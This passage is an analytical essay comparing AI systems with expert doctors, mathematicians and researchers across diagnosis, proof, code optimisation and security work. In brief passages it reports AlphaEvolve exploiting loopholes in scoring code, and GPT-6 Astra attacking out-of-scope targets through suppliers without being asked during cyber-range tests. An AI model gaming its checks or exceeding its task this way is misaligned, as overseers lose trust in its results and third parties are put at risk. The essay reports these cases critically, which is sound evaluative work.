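The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the systems' scores cover all 304. This doesn't explain the gap, since the systems tended to do better on the newest 56 than on the full set. Most of those 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't simply have memorised them.

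However, the doctors' performance was a low standard to beat. Of the 21 doctors, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but in practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. They also had to work from memory. Nori and colleagues banned search engines because the published cases are online and some search engines now show AI-written answers.

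The best of the 21 doctors got 41% of their cases right. If all 21 had been equally good and had each attempted the average of 36 cases, the top score would probably have been about a third, through luck alone. So some of the doctors were probably better than others, and there may well be generalists better than any of them. Nori and colleagues call their measurement of human performance a first approximation, and ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

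### Why the lead fell from four times to about two

The 2025 paper was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. Its headline claim was that the system was four times as accurate as doctors. *Science* published a revised study on 22 October 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the study's main results, which were obtained with OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of o3.

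| | 2025 preprint | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated panel, teaching cases | 80–85.5% | 83.2% |
| Generalists working from memory, teaching cases | 19.9% | 22% |
| Generalists with reference materials, teaching cases | – | 36.1% |
| Simulated panel, emergency cases | – | 80.3% |
| Generalists, emergency cases | – | 46.8% |

The system's accuracy hardly changed between the two versions. The comparison changed because doctors could now look things up, using textbooks and the internet according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). On the teaching cases, the system was

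$$\frac{83.2}{22} \approx 3.8 \quad\text{times as accurate as doctors without references, and}\quad \frac{83.2}{36.1} \approx 2.3$$

times as accurate as doctors with them.

Access to references closed about 14 points of a 61-point gap. Missing knowledge may account for more of the system's lead than that, because a book doesn't give a generalist everything a specialist knows. Somebody who has never heard of a disease can't look it up by name, and a list of symptoms may match dozens of pages. The result does show that testing doctors from memory exaggerates a system's advantage. If any doctors came across the published cases while searching, the 36.1% would be too high, which the ban in the preprint was meant to prevent.

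The second set of cases consists of 325 patients whom a hospital admitted from its emergency department, and doctors could use references there too, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports. The doctors scored nearly 11 points higher on these patients than on the teaching cases, while the system scored 3 points lower. This roughly fits the breadth condition, since one person is less likely to know about an unusual disease. But the two sets also differ in how much the records contain and how hard the cases are, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth.

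Most of the system's accuracy came from the language model. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt got 78.9% of the teaching cases right, at about $8,400 a case, according to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026). The simulated panel of five roles added about four points and saved around $3,000 a case. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to accuracy or cost.

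Weaker models gained more. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to nearly 69%, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5 got only 72% of the teaching cases right by itself, less than the older GPT-5, but nearly 87% with the simulated panel. The five roles gave it no new medical facts, so it must have already had much of the necessary knowledge and failed to use it, as models did in the two-fact experiments described earlier.

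UA.News points out that specialists or medical teams normally review such cases, and neither took part in either version of the study. The results are good evidence that these systems can beat a lone generalist on difficult written cases, but they don't show how the systems compare with a panel.

### A test with no healthy patients

Every patient in the teaching cases had a serious condition. Nori and colleagues note that they therefore couldn't measure how often their system would diagnose a disease in someone who was well or had only a minor illness.

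This matters because a system that is good at finding rare diseases can still be wrong most of the time when it reports one. Suppose it detects a disease in 90% of the people who have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those who don't. If a share $\pi$ of patients have the disease, the chance that a positive result is right is

$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a test gives the right result for 95% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it. The chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease is 95% in a set of teaching cases where half the patients have it, but less than 2% in a general practice where one patient in 1,000 does. Similarly, a family doctor who assumes that a headache is harmless will do badly on cases from a medical journal, but the assumption is sensible in general practice, where nearly all headaches are harmless. Such habits, rather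 than a lack of knowledge, may explain part of the doctors' low score.

### Patients in an emergency department

For its most realistic test, an earlier study in *Science* (April 2026) used unedited patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston instead of teaching cases. The researchers gave these records to OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* reports the share of correct diagnoses at two points in the visit. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) explains that near misses also counted as correct.

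| | o1 | Higher-scoring doctor | Lower-scoring doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| When ready for admission | 81% | 79% | 70% |

There were 76 patients, according to M3 Global Research, so the model's lead over the better doctor was about nine patients at triage and one or two at admission. With so few patients, the margin of error around the 67% is about 11 points either way. The difference between the model and the doctors is somewhat more certain than that because they were compared on the same patients, but the result at admission is close to a tie.

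The model's lead over the doctors was largest when the records contained the least information. At triage, a fever could come from dozens of diseases in many specialties, so wide knowledge may have helped the model think of more of them. By admission, test results had ruled most of them out, and the better doctor had almost caught up. But the study didn't sort patients by the number of specialties their case involved, so it can't confirm this explanation. The model may just be better at estimating which illness is most likely from little information.

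The model also had only text to work from. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers stressed this limit, because doctors also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A doctor in the room can see that a patient is grey and sweating before anyone writes it down, and a comparison based on past records doesn't test that skill.

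Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said that models of this type can reason about diagnoses at "the highest levels of human performance". Two doctors are too few to support that claim, since neither is likely to be the best diagnostician in the hospital, let alone in the world. Rodman also said that nobody should conclude from the study that patients don't need doctors, and he and his colleagues called for trials in real patient care.

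Other results from the same year are less favourable. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which leading models were accurate at final diagnoses but weaker at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Breadth should help most with these lists. A model that can name the final diagnosis has usually learned about the disease, so a lack of medical facts can't fully explain the weakness. This again suggests that models don't always use what they have learned.

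A system that names more diseases correctly than a doctor could still do more harm if it underestimated how serious patients' conditions were. SAN cites a study from February 2026 in which ChatGPT made this mistake in 52% of cases. It told one patient who was close to a diabetic emergency or respiratory failure to monitor the symptoms instead of seeking immediate care. The study tested a different system from o1 on a different task.

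### A simulated hospital record

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system that does more than diagnose. MIRA works inside a copy of a hospital's electronic records and has more than 85,000 options to choose from. It can question a simulated patient, request an examination, order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit the patient. The simulated patient is a language model that answers from the history a real patient gave at Beth Israel Deaconess.

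The researchers compared MIRA with two groups of doctors in Germany on 311 of these cases. One group had four board-certified doctors, who had completed their specialist training. The other had two board-certified doctors and four residents, who were still in training. This mix resembles the usual staff of a German emergency department.

| | MIRA | Four board-certified doctors | Mixed group of six |
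|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Correct diagnoses, pancreatitis only | 95.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
| Cases in which they requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of the hospital's own blood tests that they requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Share of the hospital's own scans that they requested | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA's lead over the board-certified doctors is about 30 of the 311 patients, too many to be due to chance. But the comparison did little to test breadth, because every patient had one of only eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a urinary infection. Most of these are common in emergency departments, and no case required a doctor to combine knowledge from two specialties.

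The figures for examinations and blood tests suggest another explanation. MIRA requested a physical examination more often than the board-certified doctors and ordered nearly twice as many of the relevant blood tests, though it requested a smaller share of the scans than either group. Doctors know that they can examine a patient with stomach pain, so a skipped examination does not show a gap in their knowledge. At least part of MIRA's advantage may therefore come from thoroughness, which takes a program almost no effort but takes up a tired doctor's time.

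The format probably also slowed the doctors down. Hospital software lets a doctor order a standard group of blood tests, such as a full blood count, with one click. Ferber and colleagues removed these groups to make the task harder for MIRA, so both MIRA and the doctors had to pick each test from a list of 246. A program can easily select 30 tests one by one, but a person may stop after ten.

The eligibility rule also suggests that the doctors' scores understate what doctors can do. A case was eligible only if the emergency department diagnosis matched the final one, so the doctors who treated these patients had reached the right general answer by the time of admission. Because cases were selected this way, the match does not measure those doctors' skill, but it shows that doctors who met the patients could solve cases that doctors in the simulation often missed.

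Reviewers for the journal *Nature* raised several of these problems with an earlier version, which had only the mixed group of six. In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that none of the six was a board-certified emergency doctor. Ferber and colleagues explain in the final paper that emergency medicine isn't a separate specialty in Germany, and they report the group of four board-certified doctors as a stronger comparison. Another reviewer asked for a comparison with a panel of more experienced specialists, which the published paper doesn't include.

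One score in that early version shows how easily a test can favour a machine. MIRA scored 94.6% and the doctors 5.1% for recording the drugs that patients were already taking at home. The doctors had often written "continue home meds", which is normal practice, but the scoring method counted it as listing no drugs.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether MIRA could tell which patients needed to stay in hospital. It admitted all 38 who did, but also nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer than sending home one who needs to stay, but a hospital that followed such advice would fill its beds faster. No doctors took this test, so we can't tell whether MIRA was more cautious than they would have been.

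### Against a real panel

When a cancer case is too broad for one doctor, hospitals can take it to a tumour board, where surgeons, cancer doctors, radiologists, pathologists and others meet to decide how to treat the patient. For *OpenTumorBoard*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of 219 such meetings from YouTube, covering 611 patients and ten specialist roles.

One discussion shows what a panel adds. Somebody proposed giving a man another course of radiation to the area where his prostate had been. The proposal was dropped after the radiation oncologist pointed out that the man had already received 71.8 gray there. After 32 turns, the board agreed to monitor him instead by tracking how fast a marker in his blood was doubling. None of the facts was obscure, but it took the right specialist to see that the earlier dose ruled out the plan.

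Li and colleagues built two tests from the recordings. In the first, a model receives a summary of the case and the slides shown at the meeting, and answers a question that the board put to one of its specialists. In the second, it simulates the whole discussion and reaches a conclusion. Another language model compares the result with what the real specialists said and grades it from 1 to 5.

On the specialists' questions, the best of nine models scored 3.43 and four scored below 3. All nine were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so this test did not include the strongest commercial systems. Depending on the model, between 5.6% and 43.5% of answers contained an error serious enough to affect care. On whole meetings, the best score among all the models tested was 2.78, which is less than halfway to full marks because the scale starts at 1.

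Models trained specifically on medicine did no better than general ones, which suggests that a shortage of medical facts was not the main problem. But the models differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training. Li and colleagues tested the effect of training directly on one small model and found a modest gain. Its score on whole meetings rose from 1.58 to 1.67 after training on the recorded discussions, and then to 1.86 after reinforcement learning.

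These scores measure agreement with a panel, not who was right, so they don't prove that a panel still beats AI. A model that proposed a better treatment than the panel did would lose marks, and this scoring method prevents any system from scoring higher than the specialists it is compared with. To find out who was right, researchers would need to know what happened to the patients afterwards.

The scores also lack a human baseline. Because cancer specialists can reasonably disagree, a second tumour board given the same slides might score well below 5 against the first. A score of 3.5 would mean the best model matched the first board about as closely as another group of specialists did, while a score of 4.5 would put the models far behind. Without that figure, the fairest reading is that these models don't yet reproduce what a panel does, and that their serious errors are a reason not to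 replace a panel with them.

Real medical work also involves many steps, and a system can fail at any of them. *PhysicianBench* tests models on tasks from 21 specialties, using real patient records. An average task takes 27 operations, such as finding an old test result or entering a prescription. The best of 12 models completed 46% of the tasks on the first attempt. If each operation succeeded independently with probability $q$ and a single failure spoiled the task, then

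$$q^{27} = 0.46, \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx 0.97.$$

A model could get 97% of the steps right and still fail more than half the tasks. Knowledge of 21 specialties would be of limited use to a hospital if the system lost track of the patient's records during a task.

### How to isolate breadth

None of these studies varied breadth while holding everything else constant. Researchers could do this by sorting cases by the number of specialties each one requires, then giving the same cases to the system and to three kinds of human opponent: a specialist in the case's main field, a panel, and a generalist with search tools.

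| | Cases within one specialty | Cases across four specialties |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 85% | 80% |
| Specialist in the main field | 88% | 50% |
| Panel | 90% | 84% |
| Generalist with search tools | 60% | 45% |

Let $A_1$ and $A_4$ be the system's scores on the two kinds of case, and $H_1$ and $H_4$ the human scores. The part of the system's lead that comes with breadth is

$$(A_4 - H_4) - (A_1 - H_1).$$

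This difference is $30 - (-3) = 33$ points against the specialist, so breadth would explain the system's entire lead on the wider cases. It is only $35 - 25 = 10$ points against the generalist, because the system is already far ahead on cases within one specialty. It is 1 point against the panel, which beats the system on both kinds of case. A study that tested only the generalist would report a large win for AI, but it would not show that the specialist beats the system within one specialty or that the panel beats it on both kinds of case.

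In a hospital, a generalist usually decides which specialists to call before anyone knows the diagnosis. Researchers who choose the panel's specialists themselves, already knowing the diagnosis, give the panel an advantage that no hospital has. If they let a generalist choose instead, a wrong referral will count against the panel, as it would in real life.

The cases also have to be unpublished, so that neither side can find or remember the answers. They should include healthy people, and the correct diagnosis should come from outcome data, such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease.

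Such a study would be expensive because it would take so much of specialists' time. The formula used earlier for a symptom and hospital readmissions gives about 900 cases on each side to detect the difference between 80% and 85%, or somewhat fewer if both sides attempt the same cases. The doctors in the 2025 preprint spent about 12 minutes on a case. At that speed, four specialists who each reviewed all 900 cases would work a total of 720 hours. A real tumour board takes longer, with a median of 17 minutes of discussion per patient in the recordings.

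Hospital trials have begun, though their aims differ. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel Deaconess published a study in *The Lancet* in October 2026, in which the AMIE system took part in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans a trial at the same hospital. Patients who agree will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. When the two disagree, only the patient's later outcome can show which was better.

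## Systems at work in research and software

Microsoft's hospital trial will compare a system with doctors on patients whose illnesses should eventually become clear. In research there is often nobody to compare a system with, because the problem is still open. A system that solves an open problem has done what everyone who tried before it failed to do with the tools and time they had. How impressive this is depends on who tried, since the best experts have worked on some open problems for decades without solving them, while others have had little attention.

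Observing real work has drawbacks that a trial avoids. No group of experts gets the same problems, budget and deadline as the AI, so nobody knows what people would have achieved. Companies also test their own systems and decide which results to publish. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported progress on ten long-standing problems in August 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without a solution. Readers therefore can't tell whether the system succeeded on ten problems out of 12 or ten out of 4,000.

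A single success can still show that something is possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats AI's mathematical results up to July 2026 as an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to research. Measuring how often it does requires a list of problems set in advance.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is the clearest case where both conditions hold. A program can check a formal proof, and no mathematician knows every field.

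The mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued 1,217 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were still open when Epoch AI built a test from the catalogue. The problems vary greatly in difficulty, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that many proved easy once somebody made a modest effort. Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to choose the most significant and difficult ones, and he chose 68. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says a solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

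To solve a problem, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also used. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

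Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, of which the successful ones account for less than $5,400. Nobody knew in advance which problems the model could solve.

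Its 172 attempts at the other problems all failed. If each had had a 2% chance of success and the attempts had been independent, the chance of this would have been

$$0.98^{172} \approx 3\%.$$

The model's average success rate on those problems was therefore probably below 2%. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so the 68 problems seem to divide into a few that it can solve fairly reliably and many for which it lacks an idea.

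These results don't show how the model compares with the best expert, because no mathematician was given the same $300 and 72 hours for each problem. Writing a formal proof also adds work that mathematicians rarely do. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, much of it to derive a deep result that the ordinary proof cited. A model may therefore find the right idea but run out of money before it finishes the formal proof.

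By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release that month. Bloom estimated in August that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Epoch AI published its list on 1 September, so OpenAI couldn't choose the 68 problems to suit its successes. The overlap between the list and OpenAI's release is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's own selection, though OpenAI didn't work within Epoch AI's budget.

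### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the true rate could be higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

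People apparently did little of the mathematical work. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Some of the best-known results did not follow the usual procedure, including one on the Riemann zeta function, which a person also edited for readability. Outsiders can't fully check this account because OpenAI has not released the model or the prompts.

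Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. To check the rest, a reader has to follow the argument. Sutherland expects most of them to be right or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Early evidence supported him. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI withdrew all three. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, it also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that figure counts only fatal errors found within a day, so it is little evidence of how many errors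 remain.

Checking ordinary proofs takes a lot of expert time. For First Proof, a test of AI on new research problems in June 2026, the organisers paid specialists to grade the answers over two days of intensive review. Scientific American reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. A model that needs three hours per result can therefore produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can check them.

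OpenAI has made larger claims too. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. On 26 October it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, in any number of dimensions; a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain puzzles; and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* and Inc. Russia describe what outsiders can examine.

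| Claim | Lean version | Outside review, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős problems in Epoch AI's attempts | Yes | Passed Epoch AI's checker |
| 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results | Three withdrawn and at least 14 revised |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Lean proof doesn't match the paper |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Yes | Three specialists are checking it, two of whom helped develop the hypothesis |
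| Kakeya conjecture | Ordinary proof published | Mathematicians have begun to study it |
| Yang–Mills | Proof withheld (1,147 pages) | Five physicists are deciding what to do with it |

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose the goal is to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version covers only even numbers below 100. Lean will accept a correct proof of this trivial statement. Epoch AI guarded against the problem by supplying the statements itself. An automatic process produced the ones that had no existing Lean version, and Bloom reviewed each of them.

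There is a related gap in the Navier–Stokes result. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers of the paper may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

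Correct proofs can also be hard to use. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better than usual. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof.

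A correct proof of an open problem is still an advance on what mathematicians had managed, but a system can be ahead of the best experts at finding proofs and well behind them at explaining proofs or choosing what to prove. Where a proof's ideas came from can also matter. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on Navier–Stokes, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, the result owes more to human work than OpenAI's account suggests.

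### Programs that improve programs

A proof is either valid or not, but many useful problems have a score that can rise a little at a time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind, and Novikov and colleagues described it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person writes a first program and a scoring test, and the system then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some earlier programs and their scores from a database.
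2. A language model reads them and proposes changes to the code.
3. A computer runs the new program and scores the result.
4. The database keeps promising programs, including some that work differently from the current best.

The fourth step matters because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that a better program can use. The language model's parameters don't change during this process. The system improves because each proposal can build on what has worked so far.

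Its best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that takes 48. A computer can apply the method to large matrices by splitting them into blocks, then splitting the blocks again. With $k$ levels of splitting, the number of multiplications falls to

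$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^k$$

of what Strassen's method needs. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels, so the saving is about 10%. Mathematicians already knew methods with 46 multiplications, but those rely on $ab$ being equal to $ba$, which isn't true when $a$ and $b$ are themselves matrices. They therefore don't work on blocks. Researchers have since found a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

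The human record was hard to beat, since specialists had tried for over fifty years to improve on 49 multiplications. The gain is small, and computers also spend time on additions and on moving data. Google says another program produced by AlphaEvolve, which assigns jobs to machines, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, but nobody outside Google can check that figure.

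Novikov and colleagues did report how often AlphaEvolve failed to beat the record. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It again matched many records and beat some, but it was also good at finding loopholes in the scoring code. For example, if a test checks a curve at only 1,000 points, a search may find a curve that breaks the rules between them. Such loopholes lead to false acceptances, and the researchers had to rewrite the tests to close them.

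### Flaws in software

Running a program can often show whether it has a suspected security flaw, because the claim is about what the program will do. Suppose a model flags an image file that may make a photo viewer read memory it shouldn't. A tester can open the file in a version of the viewer that stops whenever this happens. Other flaws are harder to test automatically. If a website shows one customer another customer's bill, nothing crashes, so someone has to specify who may see what before a test can detect the flaw.

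A program's maintainers provide a further check, because they decide whether a flaw is real and worth fixing. In 2024, a Google system called Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and the developers fixed it the same day. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, classed 14 of them as high severity. In both programs, the systems found flaws that years of checking by experts and automatic tools had missed. The reports don't show how many flaws the systems missed that an expert would have found.

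Maintainers have also received many false reports. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of poor AI-written reports. A person can ask a model for a convincing report without running the program, and the maintainer then has to check it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Success is easy to check because the model either reaches the target or doesn't. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated how long the same work would take a person, but didn't directly compare the model with the best experts. Ranges are also easier than real networks in that no defenders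 respond to the attack.

A test that measures only whether a model reaches its target can miss what else the model does. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task through their software suppliers, without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. A human security tester who did this would probably lose the contract, even if the attack were skilled.

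### Two literatures that nobody had read together

In all of these examples, a checker could test the attempts. The breadth condition suggests that a system could also make discoveries by connecting facts that no one person knows all of.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that such connections exist. One group of medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thicker blood and platelets that clump together. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups almost never cited each other. Swanson, who had no medical training, read both and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it improved cold tolerance in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another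 disease.

When one literature linked $A$ to $B$ and another linked $B$ to $C$, Swanson looked for a link between $A$ and $C$ that nobody had studied. In his example, $A$ is fish oil, $B$ is the state of the blood and $C$ is Raynaud's syndrome. He later used the method to connect magnesium with migraine.

A language model is trained on far more papers than Swanson read. In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised so much had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a fairly intelligent person with the same knowledge would constantly notice that a treatment for one disease might work for another.

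The writer Scott Alexander replied on Patel's podcast in 2025 that people also miss most of the connections between things they know. Someone can use two words for decades without noticing that they share a root. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that a model runs only when prompted, whereas a researcher's mind wanders between problems in the shower. He proposed running a model continuously on random pairs of ideas and using a second model to pick out the interesting results. The experiments on combining experts' facts suggest a third answer, since models had often learned both facts but failed to connect them unless they wrote out the linking step.

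Cost is also part of the explanation. A field with 10,000 topics has

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million}$$

pairs of topics. Suppose 50 of these pairs hide a useful discovery, and a model that judges them accepts all 50 but also accepts one in 1,000 of the others. It will produce a list of about 50,000 pairs, of which 50 are worth having. In mathematics, a proof checker could sort through such a list. In medicine, each entry might need a laboratory experiment and then a trial, so knowing both literatures solves only the cheaper half of the problem.

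### Connections made since

Models have become very good at reading the literature. Scientific American calls them "unrivaled" at searching and combining it on any mathematical topic. An early example came to light through a false claim in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know a solution. GPT-5 had discovered no new mathematics, but it had found published papers that Bloom, who maintained the list, had missed.

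Breadth probably also helps with real proofs. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes Bloom's comment on a later result, in which he says that AI often succeeds with approaches a person might dismiss as a waste of time. He credits "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with many technical methods. No published experiment separates the effect of patience, which comes from cheap computing, from that of familiarity, which comes from breadth. One could test this by limiting a model to papers from a single field and counting the proofs it can no longer find.

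OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 are harder to interpret. Experts who studied the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without citing them properly. If so, the model did what Swanson did and applied an existing idea to a problem where it was useful, but some of the credit belongs to the people who had the idea. OpenAI had originally said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

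In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, suggested how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but hadn't yet published it. New Scientist reported that the system had received one of the team's earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer. Penadés said the pieces of the answer had all been published separately and the system had put them together. Combining published findings in this way is close to Swanson's method, but a person had chosen the question and supplied some of the relevant reading.

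In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, the discovery doesn't show that a model with wide knowledge found something in the published literature that specialists had overlooked. Measuring Claude's contribution would require comparing what the group knew before and after using the model.

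None of these cases is as clear-cut as the fish oil case, where the starting papers were public, the person who proposed the idea had not helped write them, and a later trial supported it. Together, though, they weaken the premise of Patel's question, since AI systems have clearly started to make useful connections, usually on problems that a person has already chosen.

### When the researchers reject the result

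In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues also found that systems did badly at picking the problem and deciding whether a result answers it. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

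Engineering work can be checked automatically because code either runs or stops with an error, but no comparable test shows whether an experiment answers the question that motivated it. For example, an agent asked to test whether a new training method makes models more honest could write flawless code, measure how often the models say "I'm not sure" and report a large improvement. The work would pass every automatic test, but an expert would still reject the result because a model can say those words without being any more honest.

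The study has only two cases, and its human standard was unusually demanding. The original authors knew their questions better than anyone and had already answered them in their own way, so they may have been hard to convince. No other human researchers attempted the same questions, so we don't know how many human attempts the authors would have rejected. Both models have also since been followed by stronger ones. The study is better evidence of where the agents fell short than of how far behind they were.

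Even in the successful projects, people still judge what is worth finding. Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude Mythos Preview to search for weaknesses in cryptography. The model could test whether a weakness was real, but the researchers had to insist on ones worth finding. According to Willison, their prompts included a reminder that they were not looking for "low hanging fruit" and wanted findings that were hard.

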